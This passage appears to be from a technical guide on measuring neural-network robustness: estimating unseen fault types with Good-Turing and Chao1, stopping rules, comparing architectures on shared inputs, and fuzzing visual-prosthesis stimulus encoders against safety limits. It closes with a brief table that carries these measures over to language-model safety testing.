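The cluster bootstrap also gives no useful upper bound when there are no failures, since every resampled set will have none either. The tester can then apply the 3/n rule, with n as the number of seeds. If none of the 1,000 seeds has a failure, the 95% upper bound on the network's failure rate for new inputs is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. Using the 100,000 samples as n would give 0.003%, which is far too low.

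### Estimating the fault types that remain

Resampling can't estimate how many fault types the test has missed, because it never produces a type that was not in the original results. Ecologists have a similar problem when they catch some of the insects in a forest and want to know how many species remain unseen. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to fuzzing, the practice of running a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. In a robustness test, each failing sample corresponds to a caught insect, and its fault type corresponds to the insect's species.

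Types that appear only once or twice are the most informative, since the test came close to missing them. If it has found many such types, there are probably others that it did miss. Let $n$ be the number of failing samples, $S$ the number of types found, $f_1$ the number of types seen exactly once and $f_2$ the number seen exactly twice. The Good-Turing estimator, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during their wartime work on the Enigma cipher, gives

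$$\text{chance that the next fault is of a new type} \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Another formula, called Chao1, estimates the total number of types:

$$\text{total number of types} \approx S + \frac{n-1}{n} \cdot \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

Suppose a test finds 554 faults of 16 types, with six types seen once and three seen twice. The chance that the next fault is of a new type is 6/554, or 1.1%. The Chao1 estimator puts the total at $16 + 36/6$, or about 22 types, so the test has probably missed around six. A related formula predicts that another 554 faults would bring the number of types found to about 20.

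The 1.1% is the chance that the next fault is of a new type, and the chance per sample is lower. If 2% of samples fail, the 554 faults came from about 27,700 samples, and the chance that the next sample reveals a new type is about 0.02%.

Small changes in the data can change the Chao1 estimate a lot. If two types instead of three had appeared twice, the estimate would be 25, and if only one had, it would be 34. The formula gives a lower bound, and it is most accurate when the rare types are about equally rare. A tester should ignore any estimate above the maximum class-pair coverage for the seeds used.

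### When these estimates fail

Both formulas assume that the test draws samples independently and that each type has a fixed chance of appearing. The seeds, radius and method of generating samples therefore have to stay the same throughout. The estimates cover only failures this test could find, so they leave out mistakes on any class without seeds.

Taking many samples around one seed can also distort this estimate. If one odd picture produces 40 failures of the same type, that type looks common, even though the test would have missed it without that picture. The tester can deal with this by using Chao2, a version of the formula that counts seeds instead of failing samples. If nine of the 16 types appear around only one seed and three appear around exactly two, the estimate becomes $16 + 81/6$, or about 30 types instead of 22. I would trust Chao2 more for a robustness test with many samples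 per seed.

Guided search violates the assumption that the chance of finding each type stays fixed. A fuzzer that saves inputs that produce new results and then alters them becomes more likely to find similar results. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this adaptive bias and propose estimators designed to handle it. In a robustness test, a search that stays close to known failures will find the same types repeatedly, which lowers $f_1$ and makes the test look more complete than it is, while a search that avoids known types has the opposite effect.

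One of Böhme's examples shows how unstable the estimates can become. He used a guided fuzzer to look for new paths (distinct sequences of steps through a program) in software that reads JPEG images. Shortly before the six-hour mark, the number of paths seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000, but then rose sharply. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, and the Chao1 estimate of the total was about 6,370. After 24 hours, the estimate had fallen to about 5,200. After a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, more than the 24-hour estimate of the total.

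Böhme argues that the bias fades as new discoveries become rare, and the estimate in this example did become more stable. But Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) report in *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing* that existing estimators of this kind can be inaccurate and unstable, and often overestimate totals. These results come from ordinary software, so they are only a guide to what might happen with neural networks. It is safest to use Good-Turing and Chao1 on random samples and to exclude failures from attacks or guided searches.

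Software testers also use Good-Turing when they have found no errors. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes how the estimator can then give an upper bound on the chance that the next input reveals an error, by counting something other than errors, such as program paths. Neural networks have no good substitute for paths, since neuron coverage is only weakly connected with faults, so the 3/n rule is a better choice for a robustness tester who has found no failures.

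### When to stop

The four measures need different stopping rules. The limits used below, 1% and one percentage point, are only examples, and a tester should choose limits that suit the application.

| Measure | When to stop | Signs that the test stopped too early |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | The interval from resampling seeds is narrow enough for the decision | A few seeds supply most of the failures |
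| Fault count | Every seed has had the planned number of samples | There are too few failures for a useful interval |
| Affected-input share | Doubling the samples per seed adds less than one percentage point | Many affected seeds have exactly one failing sample |
| Class-pair coverage | The chance that the next fault is of a new type is below 1% | Many types have appeared only once, or Chao1 is far above the number found |

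The fault count has no natural stopping point, but for the failure rate, a tester can use a small trial run to work out how many seeds are needed. In the example with 40 vulnerable seeds, narrowing the interval to ±0.3 percentage points would take about 4,100 seeds.

The network at the start of this section shows why seeds with one failing sample matter. After 100 samples per seed, about 55 of the 132 affected seeds would have exactly one failure, and the affected-input share would still be less than half its final value. After 10,000 samples per seed, almost no seeds would have exactly one failure. The test of Network C is an extreme case of stopping too early, since all 60 affected seeds had one failing sample each. Even after the share stops rising, it may leave out seeds with extremely rare failures, and an attack is more likely to find those failures than further random sampling is.

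For class-pair coverage, the rate at which new types appear is a better guide to when to stop than the time since the last new type. Böhme's JPEG example shows why that time is unreliable. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had gone 18 minutes without finding a new path, but it went on to find hundreds more. After 24 hours, it had found a new path only 31 seconds earlier, although it already had roughly 94% of the paths it would find in the whole week. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues give the example of stopping when a fuzzer finds fewer than 10 new branches (points where a program can take different routes) in 15 minutes. The 1% limit in the table works similarly, since it means fewer than one new type per 100 faults. A lower limit is sensible if a rare confusion could be dangerous.

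The tester should choose the stopping rule before the test begins. Someone who recalculates a 95% interval after every batch and stops as soon as it gives the desired result will be wrong more than 5% of the time, because each check is another chance for the interval to miss the true value. PROVERO avoids this by dividing its permitted error probability among all the checks it might make. A tester who plans five checks can do the same by using a 99% interval at each one.

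## Comparing networks of different architecture or depth on shared inputs

The fault count, the affected-input share and the class-pair coverage depend only on a network's inputs and predicted classes, regardless of its depth. Their denominators (samples, seed inputs and possible class pairs) come from the test. Two networks can therefore be compared on the same scale if they accept the same inputs and have the same output classes.

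Neuron coverage has no such common scale, because its denominator is the number of units in the tested network.

### Neuron coverage across architectures

*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports coverage for two networks that classify MNIST digits, one with five hidden layers and 478 units and the other with ten hidden layers and 3,206 units. At an activation threshold of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, ordinary digits activated 61% of the smaller network's units and 17% of the larger one's. The larger network therefore had more active units (about 540, compared with about 290) but much lower coverage.

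Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test*, measured coverage on ten networks with 5 to 54 layers. They ran the LeNet family on MNIST, and ran VGG and ResNet, two families of larger image networks, on CIFAR-10. All the inputs were ordinary test images. These are the shallowest and deepest networks in each family:

| Network | Layers | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
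|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet1 | 5 | 55% | 24% | 24% |
| LeNet5 | 7 | 83% | 67% | 64% |
| VGG11 | 11 | 88% | 48% | 21% |
| VGG19 | 19 | 88% | 42% | 17% |
| ResNet18 | 21 | 100% | 75% | 43% |
| ResNet50 | 54 | 100% | 59% | 20% |

In Li and colleagues' results, coverage rises with depth in the LeNet family, which contradicts their conclusion that coverage decreases as depth increases. In the other two families, coverage hardly changes with depth at the lowest threshold and falls with depth at the highest. The threshold can also reverse a ranking. For example, ResNet50 has higher coverage than VGG11 at 0.75 but slightly lower at 0.9.

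The number of units in a network depends on how they are counted. The LeNet percentages fit a count that treats each convolutional filter as one unit, which gives 42 units for LeNet1 and 258 for LeNet5. Harel-Canada and colleagues list 15,230 units for a convolutional network with only four layers, so they seem to count each filter separately at every position in the image. LeNet1's 24% is 10 of its 42 units, and these may be its ten outputs, one for each digit.

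A measure with an awkward scale could still be useful if it rose and fell with robustness. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested this for neuron coverage in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. They trained 25 networks from four families, then retrained each one separately on images from three attacks, for 100 networks in total. They compared coverage with the CLEVER score, an estimate of how far an image can change before the network might misclassify it. The rank correlations were weak and negative, from −0.16 to −0.29, so networks with higher coverage tended to be slightly less robust. Adding attack images to the tests often raised coverage, but larger rises did not go with larger gains in robustness after retraining.

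Of the 100 networks, 75 are retrained versions of the other 25, so they are not 100 independent pieces of evidence. The correlations also mix architectures, so if one family has both high coverage and low robustness for unrelated reasons, the two measures will seem linked. Dong and colleagues found that some of their correlations changed direction from one family to another.

Harel-Canada and colleagues asked whether raising coverage helps a test find failures. They added a term to two standard attacks to favor inputs that activate inactive units, and generated 2,095 test sets for eight networks. With two attacks and four thresholds, this gave 64 possible correlations between coverage and the attacks' success rate. Only two were strong and positive, and 33 were negative. Part of this may be due to the method, because an attack optimized for two objectives will probably do worse at each. The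 average success rate fell from 65% to 35% as the weight on coverage increased. The experiment is a good reason not to make coverage the target of a search, though it doesn't show that active units prevent failures.

### The shared-input procedure

A fair comparison of two or more networks has six steps:

1. Run every network on the same labelled inputs and record its accuracy. Draw the seed inputs at random from those that all the networks classify correctly.
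2. Fix the distance measure, the radius and the pixel scale before looking at any failures.
3. Generate the perturbed samples once, with the same number around every seed, and save them.
4. Discard every sample in a contested region. These regions depend only on the seeds and the radius, so every network loses the same samples.
5. Run every network on all the remaining samples.
6. Report each network's fault count, affected-input share and class-pair coverage, with the number of samples.

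The fourth step is slower than MuL2's preferred method, which checks only the failures, but it gives every network the same denominator.

Testing both networks on the same samples makes the comparison more precise. If network A fails on 300 of 15,000 samples and network B fails on 240 of a separate 15,000, the difference of 60 has a 95% margin of about ±45. If both networks receive the same samples and share 200 failures, the margin is about ±23, because the shared failures cancel out. These margins are valid only if the samples are independent, so the tester should resample the seeds, as in the previous section, to get a realistic interval.

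Testers can reuse the same random samples across networks, but not images from an attack that uses a network's gradients. Those images are designed to fool that particular network, so a second network would appear more robust on them than it is. The tester should attack each network separately, with the same method, radius and number of steps.

### LeNet1 against LeNet5

Downing and Bultan followed part of this procedure when they compared LeNet1 and LeNet5. They tested both networks on the same 1,000 seed images, which both classified correctly, but gave the networks equal time instead of equal numbers of samples.

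| Test | LeNet1 faults | LeNet5 faults | Ratio | LeNet1 class pairs | LeNet5 class pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius 4, two hours, clipping | 10,798 | 554 | 19.5 | 56 of 90 | 16 of 90 |
| Radius 4, two hours, rejection | 4,897 | 123 | 39.8 | 20 of 90 | 5 of 90 |
| Radius 11, 20 minutes | 15,294 | 11,756 | 1.3 | Not given | Not given |

Downing and Bultan conclude from the tests at radius 4 that LeNet5 is more robust than LeNet1. This conclusion is somewhat uncertain because LeNet5 has seven layers and LeNet1 has five, so LeNet5 may have processed fewer samples within the time limit. The paper gives no sample counts. If LeNet5 processed only about a twentieth as many samples as LeNet1 in the clipping test, the two networks had the same failure rate in that test.

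The rejection test makes this explanation unlikely. MuL2 discarded 98.54% of the samples in that test before they reached the network, so a slow network would have delayed it much less. If speed were the only difference, the ratio should have shrunk, but it doubled.

The test at radius 11 gives a rough limit on the effect of speed. LeNet5 misclassified 12,098 samples in 20 minutes (before MuL2 removed the contested ones), so it ran at least that many. At the same speed, it would have run at least 72,588 in two hours, which makes its failure rate at radius 4 at most 554/72,588, or 0.76%, below the roughly 2% that Downing and Bultan aimed for. If LeNet1 failed at roughly that target rate, its failure rate was at least 2.6 times LeNet5's.

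LeNet5 therefore seems more robust than LeNet1 at this radius, but "19.5 times" is not a reliable measure of its advantage. Assuming LeNet5 is no faster than LeNet1, LeNet1's true failure rate in the clipping test is probably between about 3 and 20 times LeNet5's.

At radius 11 the ratio falls to 1.3. LeNet5's advantage may be limited to small disturbances. Alternatively, most samples may fail at this radius, so the fault count mainly measures how many samples each network processed. Knowing the number of samples would let a reader distinguish between these explanations.

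The difference in class-pair coverage may partly reflect the difference in fault count. LeNet1 had almost 20 times as many faults, so rare confusions had many more chances to appear. To check whether its failures are more varied, a tester could draw 554 of its 10,798 faults at random, count the fault types among them, and repeat this many times. Ecologists call this method rarefaction. A type that occurred ten times among the 10,798 faults would have only a 41% chance of appearing in a draw of 554. If LeNet1 still averaged well over 16 types, its failures would be more varied as well as more frequent.

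Downing and Bultan do not report the share of inputs affected for either network. LeNet5's share is at most 55.4%, since its 554 faults can affect at most 554 of the 1,000 seeds. LeNet1 had enough faults to affect every seed, but they could also have been concentrated around a small minority of the seeds.

### ResNet50 against Inception-V3

Downing and Bultan also tested two ImageNet networks for two hours each, with 2,000 correctly classified inputs:

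| Network | Image size | Radius | Fault count | Class-pair coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 224 × 224 | 4 | 1,310 | 132 |
| Inception-V3 | 299 × 299 | 15 | 909 | 194 |

Inception-V3 looks more robust by fault count, and ResNet50 looks more robust by class-pair coverage. Neither ranking is sound, because the two networks were tested with different radii and image sizes. A larger radius can bring more classes within reach, which might explain Inception-V3's higher coverage. Inception-V3's images are also larger, so it may have processed fewer samples. Downing and Bultan present these tests as evidence that MuL2 works on large networks and don't rank the two.

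To make the radii more comparable, a tester can keep the typical change per pixel value the same. An L2 radius of $r$ spread evenly over $n$ values changes each one by $r/\sqrt{n}$. If the values in network A's images have a range of $w_A$ and those in network B's have a range of $w_B$, the radius for B should be

$$r_B = r_A \cdot \frac{w_B}{w_A} \cdot \sqrt{\frac{n_B}{n_A}}$$

A colour image has three values per pixel, so ResNet50 takes 150,528 values and Inception-V3 takes 268,203. The square root of their ratio is 299/224, or about 1.33. If both networks use the same pixel range, ResNet50's radius of 4 corresponds to 5.3 for Inception-V3, and the radius of 15 used for Inception-V3 was 2.8 times too large.

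Downing and Bultan do not state the pixel range for either network, and this can matter more than the image size:

| ResNet50 range | Inception-V3 range | Matching radius for Inception-V3 | Actual radius of 15, relative to the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 255 | 0 to 255 | 5.3 | 2.8 times as large |
| 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 10.7 | 1.4 times as large |
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 255 | 681 | 0.02 times as large |

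The ranges in the table are only examples, but they show that a reader can't be sure which network faced the larger disturbance. Under L-infinity, the tester needs to adjust only for the range, because the radius applies to each value separately.

The same change per value may do less damage to a larger image, because random noise on a finer grid of pixels tends to average out when a network combines neighbouring pixels. It is better to perturb one original photograph and then let each network's software resize and rescale it, so that both networks start from the same perturbed picture. Resizing may remove some of the noise, but it would also do so in use, so the test compares the two complete systems.

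### What shared inputs leave out

Selecting inputs that every network classifies correctly removes the weaker network's ordinary mistakes from the comparison. It also removes images that only the stronger network gets right, many of which are probably difficult.

In an invented example, network A classifies 9,800 of 10,000 images correctly and network B classifies 9,000 correctly. Both are right on 8,900 images, so A alone is right on 900 and B alone on 100. Each network has an affected-input share of 10% on the 8,900 images and 40% on the images that only it classifies correctly.

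| Measure | A | B | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected-input share on the 8,900 shared images | 10.0% | 10.0% | Neither |
| Affected-input share on each network's own correct images | 12.8% | 10.3% | B |
| Share of all 10,000 images that are correct and unaffected | 85.5% | 80.7% | A |

The second row makes A look worse because it includes 900 difficult images that B got wrong before the test began. Comparing the networks only on shared images removes this unfairness but doesn't show A's higher accuracy. The third row gives robust accuracy, which counts ordinary mistakes against both networks.

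The remedy is to report each network's accuracy and the number of shared inputs next to the robustness results. That number matters most when comparing many networks, because each extra network can only shrink the shared set. One inaccurate network could remove most of the difficult images for all the others, in which case comparing the networks in pairs may be better.

### Testing whether the difference could be chance

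With shared inputs, a tester can use McNemar's test, a standard statistical test for paired yes/no results. Suppose the tester examines 1,000 shared inputs with the same samples for both networks and gets these results:

| | Affected in B | Unaffected in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Affected in A** | 200 | 120 | 320 |
| **Unaffected in A** | 40 | 640 | 680 |
| **Total** | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

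The affected-input share is 32% for A and 24% for B. The 840 inputs on which the networks agree give no information about which is better, so the test uses only the other 160. If the two networks were equally robust, each of these inputs would be equally likely to be affected in A or in B, like 160 tosses of a fair coin. The test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c} = \frac{(120 - 40)^2}{160} = 40$$

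Here $b$ is the number of inputs affected only in A, and $c$ is the number affected only in B. Values above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and a value of 40 less than once in a billion tests, so chance is not a credible explanation for a value of 40.

The tester should also report the size of the difference, which is 8 percentage points with a 95% interval from 5.6 to 10.4. If the tester ignored the pairing and treated the results as two separate groups of 1,000 inputs, the interval would be wider, from 4.1 to 11.9.

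When the two networks differ on few inputs, the tester should use the exact binomial version of the test. With 12 inputs affected only in A and 4 only in B, the ratio is still three to one, but a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

McNemar's test requires independent seeds and compares only the affected-input shares. To compare fault counts, the tester can subtract B's failures from A's at each seed and bootstrap the differences. Even if the result overwhelmingly favors B, the 40 inputs affected only in B may include some very important ones, so the tester should look at them before replacing A with B.

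### Comparing distances input by input

The share of affected inputs describes robustness at only one radius. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues instead estimated each image's critical epsilon, the largest L-infinity radius within which the network provably keeps the correct class. They tested 12 fully connected MNIST networks on the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images, excluding for each network the images it misclassified.

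For each image, a search program chose radii between 0.001 and 0.399, and a verifier tried to prove that no failures existed within them. Each result narrowed the range until the program had found the largest radius on its list that the verifier could prove free of failures. If the verifier ran out of time or memory, the researchers used the largest radius it had already proved, so the estimates tend to be too low.

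Like the robustness-perturbation curve, the distribution of these values covers every radius and can show the same kind of reversal. At a radius of 0.012 (a change of about 3 grey levels on a 0-to-255 scale), the network called net kept the correct answer on 100% of its training images, while the network relu_4_1024 did so on 93%. At 0.04 (about 10 grey levels), net did so on 49% and relu_4_1024 on 66%.

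Bosman and colleagues also checked whether the same images were vulnerable in different networks. On test images that both networks in a pair classified correctly, the Spearman correlation between their critical values averaged 0.39, ranging from 0.13 for net and relu_4_1024 to 0.72 for two networks with similar designs. Two networks can therefore have similar distributions but be vulnerable on different images. Comparing critical values image by image on shared inputs, as well as plotting the distributions, would show this difference. It would also ensure that the networks are compared on the same images. Each published distribution instead covers the images its own network classified correctly, and test accuracy ranged from 75.7% to 99.6%.

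For 11 of the 12 networks, the critical values were consistent with a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. This might let a tester estimate the whole distribution from a modest number of images. But with about 100 images per network, the statistical test could easily miss a departure from this shape, and most of the distributions for adversarially trained networks did not fit it.

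The main drawback is computing time. Finding one critical value took an average of about 3.5 hours of processor time in the researchers' main setting, even though these networks are small. At that rate, 1,000 images would take about 3,500 hours. Bosman and colleagues found that the method needed too much computation to give dependable distributions for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and road signs. For a network as large as ResNet50, a tester would have to estimate the distances with attacks, which can overestimate them by missing closer failures.

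### Whether depth is the cause

Comparing LeNet1 with LeNet5 can show which of these two trained networks is more robust, but not whether depth caused the difference. LeNet5 has two more layers than LeNet1 and about six times as many units, counting each filter as one unit. Its advantage could come from its depth, its size or chance variation in training.

Ranking Bosman and colleagues' networks by the critical value of their least robust training image does not give good evidence about depth, because each position depends on a single image and a single trained network. Among the three networks with 256 units per layer, the one with two layers ranks first, followed by those with four and six, which could easily be mistaken for a sign that depth reduces robustness. Among the networks with 100 units per layer, the one with six layers ranks first, followed by those with nine and three.

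Training starts from random weights, so two networks with the same design can end up with different robustness. A tester who wants to study depth should train several networks at each depth, with the same data, training method and number of units per layer. Each trained network counts as one observation, so testing one shallow and one deep network on a million samples still compares only two networks.

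A comparison needs only a few networks if the effect is clear. With three networks at each of two depths, there are 20 ways to divide the six results into two groups of three. In 2 of these, every result in one group is higher than every result in the other, so a complete separation between deep and shallow networks would occur by chance 10% of the time. With four networks at each depth, the chance is 2 in 70, or about 3%, so four per depth is the minimum for a result below the usual 5% level.

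Adding layers of the same width also increases the total number of units and weights. The tester could train a second set of networks in which the deeper ones have narrower layers, so that all have about the same number of weights. If the deeper networks are more robust in both sets, depth is a more convincing explanation than size. The tester should report accuracy with these results too, because a deeper network that trained badly may be less robust for that reason alone.

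## Testing networks that do not output classes

A network that steers a car outputs an angle, and almost any change to the camera image will alter that angle slightly. There is no predicted class to compare with the seed input's class, so the tester has to state in advance which outputs are unacceptable. The limit can be relative, such as "within 2 degrees of the angle for the seed input", or absolute, such as "never more than 30 degrees". If $M(x')$ is the output for a sample $x'$, and the tester writes each limit in the form $V_k \leq 0$, the sample is a fault if it breaks at least one limit:

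$$\exists k:\ V_k(M(x')) > 0$$

When a fault is defined as an output beyond an absolute limit, test images do not have to stay within a small radius of the original. An output that is dangerous in itself is a fault whatever image produced it, so the tester can use blurred, rotated or even random images. The radius matters for classifiers because a heavily altered 4 may really have become a 9.

The tester can still measure the affected-input share, defined here as the share of seed inputs with at least one sample that breaks a limit. The seeds' own outputs should obey every limit, just as a classifier must classify its seeds correctly. Instead of using class pairs, the tester can measure how widely faults are spread across limits, output parts or input features.

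### Four limits for a visual prosthesis

In *Fuzzing the brain*, a December 2025 preprint published in a journal in March 2026, Downing, Bultan and three colleagues tested networks for visual prostheses. These implants electrically stimulate the retina or visual cortex to give blind people some artificial vision. Each network, called a stimulus encoder, converts a camera image into pulses for each electrode.

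The retinal encoder controls 225 electrodes and outputs three numbers for each: the frequency $f_i$ in pulses per second, the duration $p_i$ in milliseconds and the amplitude $a_i$ in microamperes. The cortical encoder controls 60 electrodes and sets only the amplitude. The researchers took their limits from published device specifications and studies, and consulted clinical experts:

| Limit | Broken when | Retinal limit | Cortical limit |
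|---|---|---|---|
| Each pulse fits into its cycle | $2p_i - 1000/f_i > 0$ | Length of the cycle | Cannot be broken |
| Charge per electrode | $p_i a_i - \epsilon_1 > 0$ | 0.628 microcoulombs | 0.0204 microcoulombs |
| Total current | $\sum_i a_i - \epsilon_2 > 0$ | 6 milliamperes | 3.6 milliamperes |
| Number of active electrodes | $\sum_i [a_i > 0] - \epsilon_3 > 0$ | 100 | 30 |

At 50 pulses per second, each cycle lasts 20 milliseconds. A pulse has two opposite phases, so 12 milliseconds per phase would take 24 milliseconds, which cannot fit in the cycle. Stimulation can exceed the third limit even when every electrode is safe by itself. If 80 retinal electrodes each deliver 80 microamperes for 1 millisecond, the charge per electrode is only 0.08 microcoulombs, but the total current is 6.4 milliamperes.

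The first two limits apply to each of the 225 electrodes and the other two to the whole array, so the retinal encoder must obey $2 \times 225 + 2 = 452$ limits. A single image could break hundreds of them, so the tester has to say whether the fault count is the number of images that break any limit or the total number of broken limits.

### The fuzzing loop

The researchers searched for violations with a fuzzer that needs only the encoder's outputs, unless the chosen coverage measure uses internal activity. It works as follows:

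1. Start with a set of seed images.
2. Choose one seed, with a lower chance for seeds already chosen many times.
3. Make ten altered copies of it, each with one random change such as a shift, a rotation, a blur or added noise.
4. Run the encoder on each copy and record the copy if its output breaks a limit.
5. Add the copy to the seed set if it raises a chosen coverage measure.
6. Return to the second step until the planned number of tests is complete.

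The second step follows the published formula. The researchers also say the choice depends on how often a seed has led to new violations, but the formula does not include this. Because altered copies can become seeds, the changes accumulate, and an image may end up looking nothing like the starting image.

The coverage measure in the fifth step determines which images the fuzzer builds on. The researchers refer to eleven measures, but their table lists 15 strategies, of which eleven use a coverage measure and four do not:

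| Family | Strategies |
|---|---|
| No coverage measure (4) | Keep no altered copies; keep all of them; use random images without seeds; make many small changes around the seed with the most violations |
| Neuron coverage (5) | Units above a fixed threshold; bins of each unit's range; values outside the range seen in training; values above that range; the most active units in each layer |
| New measures (6) | Closeness to each limit (VO-KMVP); the same, counting only violations; whether each limit has been broken; range of each output (VO-KMOC); range of each pixel; range of each image feature |

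Each strategy ran for the same length of time, so those whose measures took longer to calculate ran fewer tests. The researchers ran each strategy from six seed sets, three drawn from the encoder's training data and three from ImageNet, and averaged the results over these sets and three simulated patients. Results on the ImageNet photographs show whether violations also appear on images unlike the training data.

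### Two measures of what the search has reached

The two best-performing measures were VO-KMVP and VO-KMOC. For VO-KMVP, the fuzzer divides each quantity by its limit, so a total current of 3 milliamperes in the retinal implant gives 0.5 and one of 9 gives 1.5. It splits the range of each ratio into $K$ equal bins and counts the bins that at least one test has reached:

$$\text{VO-KMVP} = \frac{\text{bins reached}}{K \times (\text{array limits} + \text{electrode limits} \times \text{electrodes})}$$

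With ten bins per ratio, the retinal encoder would have 4,520 bins. An image that raises one electrode's charge from 1.2 to 1.5 times its limit can reach a new bin even though the charge was already over the limit, so the bins steer the search toward more severe violations.

VO-KMOC ignores the limits and applies the same idea to the raw outputs:

$$\text{VO-KMOC} = \frac{\text{bins reached}}{K \times \text{number of output values}}$$

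The retinal encoder has 675 output values, three for each electrode, and the range of each one comes from a preliminary run on other images.

Neither measure is fault coverage, because an encoder that always obeyed its limits could reach many bins on both without a single fault. Such an encoder could never reach the VO-KMVP bins above 1, so a low VO-KMVP score may mean either that the encoder is safe or that the search was weak. A tester could directly report how many of the 452 limits were broken at least once, which would be the closest equivalent of class-pair coverage.

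### Measuring the diversity of violations

A fuzzer that finds one impossible pulse can produce thousands of near-copies of it, so the researchers also scored the diversity of the violations in two ways. The first score, geometric diversity, describes the input images. The researchers used the VGG-16 network to turn each violating image into a list of feature values and stacked the lists as the rows of a matrix $A$:

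$$GD = \det(AA^T)$$

Each entry of the Gram matrix $AA^T$ compares two images by multiplying their matching features and adding up the results. The matrix's determinant is the square of the volume that the feature lists span. With two features, the determinant is 1 for the images (1, 0) and (0, 1), 0.36 for the more similar pair (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and 0 for two identical images.

This score depends on the number of images as well as their variety. Each added image multiplies the determinant by the square of its distance from the span of the earlier images, so the scores for a set of 5,000 violations and a set of 500 cannot be compared directly. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* proves that the determinant is always zero when a set has more images than features. With 512 features, that would rule out most of the large sets a fuzzer produces. The paper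 uses the determinant's logarithm because the raw value can be too large for a computer to store.

Downing and colleagues avoided the size problem by drawing five random subsets of 200 violations from each strategy's results, scoring each subset and averaging the five scores. They therefore compared the strategies on the same number of violations, and averaging reduced the influence of any one draw.

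The second score, violation-space diversity, describes the outputs. For every electrode, the researchers recorded the amplitude, how far the pulse exceeded its time limit, and how far the charge exceeded its limit (zero if it did not). They calculated the standard deviation of each value across the violations and combined the results into one number. The published formula omits the squares in the standard deviation, so as printed it always gives zero, but the intended calculation is clear.

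For the cortical encoder, the ordinary test images scored well on geometric diversity but worse than VO-KMVP and VO-KMOC on violation-space diversity. Varied images can all overload the same electrodes, so violation-space diversity is the better guide to how many different faults the encoder has.

### Many violations, little diversity

The researchers put the violation count and the diversity score on scales where 0 to 1 covers the strategies they plotted. The local search, which makes small changes around the seed with the most violations, was so extreme that they left it off the charts:

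| Encoder | Violation score of the local search | Diversity score of the local search |
|---|---|---|
| Retinal | 1.60 | −0.78 |
| Cortical | 2.80 | −0.94 |

One strategy found far more violations than any other, but they were far less varied. A tester who ranked strategies by fault count would choose it for both encoders.

Combining the two scores does not fully solve this. The researchers averaged them with equal weight, which would give the local search 0.41 for the retinal encoder and 0.93 for the cortical one. They published combined scores for several other strategies in tests that lowered one limit at a time by 10%, since some patients may tolerate less stimulation:

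| Strategy | Retinal, lowered limits | Cortical, lowered limits |
|---|---|---|
| VO-KMVP | 0.93 to 0.98 | 0.92 to 0.94 |
| VO-KMOC | 0.81 to 0.83 | 0.93 to 1.01 |
| Keep all altered copies | Not given | 0.90 to 0.93 |
| Random images | 0.49 to 0.50 | Not given |
| Best neuron-coverage measure | 0.32 | 0.40 to 0.41 |

The local search scored 0.93 on the cortical encoder, about level with the best strategies, because its very high fault count made up for almost no diversity. The tests differ slightly, but this is still a good reason to publish the count and diversity scores separately.

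The table also weakens the case for coverage guidance on the cortical encoder, where keeping every altered copy did almost as well as VO-KMVP. VO-KMVP's advantage over neuron coverage is much clearer for both encoders.

Fuzzing found impossible pulses from the retinal encoder, a fault that none of 10,000 ordinary test images triggered. By the 3/n rule, the ordinary test puts the fault rate below about 0.03% for images like those in the test set. That bound does not apply to ImageNet photographs or heavily altered images, so the two results are compatible.

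### Encoders that exchange one fault for another

The researchers then used VO-KMVP to compare six retinal encoders and three cortical ones. The original retinal encoder produced over 500,000 impossible pulses and charge violations. Most of the others came from attempts to make a later version safer, and some of these reduced one type of violation while increasing another:

| Change to the retinal encoder | Violations that fell | Violations that rose |
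|---|---|---|
| Penalty on long pulses | Charge per electrode | Total current |
| Penalties on pulse duration and frequency | Impossible pulses | Charge per electrode |

A total across all violation types would hide this exchange. The types also differ in how harmful they are, because an implant cannot deliver an impossible pulse, but too much charge can damage tissue. Devices usually have safeguards that block or reduce unsafe pulses, so a violation by the encoder does not necessarily reach the patient.

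The fault count also does not measure how far an output exceeds its limit. One cortical encoder cannot deliver more than 0.02176 microcoulombs per electrode, so its charge violations never exceed the limit by more than about 7%. It could exceed the two array limits by more than 30%, though more severe violations were rarer. The researchers note that nobody yet knows the clinical effects of each level of severity.

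The researchers claim in the abstract that their measures allow comparisons "across architectures", but they say in the results that the compared models share an architecture and differ in such things as penalties and clipping. The retinal and cortical encoders have different designs, but they also have different outputs and limits. For example, the cortical encoders had no impossible pulses because their pulse duration and frequency are fixed. The study therefore provides evidence about training choices but does not show whether one architecture is safer than another. The search also adapts to each encoder, so they did not all receive the same images, and some of the difference between them may come from the search.

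### Language models

A language model outputs text, and it can give a different answer each time it receives the same prompt. Safety testers try to make it produce harmful responses, and a judge, usually another program, decides whether each attempt succeeded. The measures carry over like this:

| Measure | Stimulus encoder | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | Share of test images that break a limit | Share of attempts that succeed |
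| Affected-input share | Share of seed images with a violation | Share of prompts with at least one success |
| Number of fault types | Limits broken at least once | Kinds of failure found at least once |

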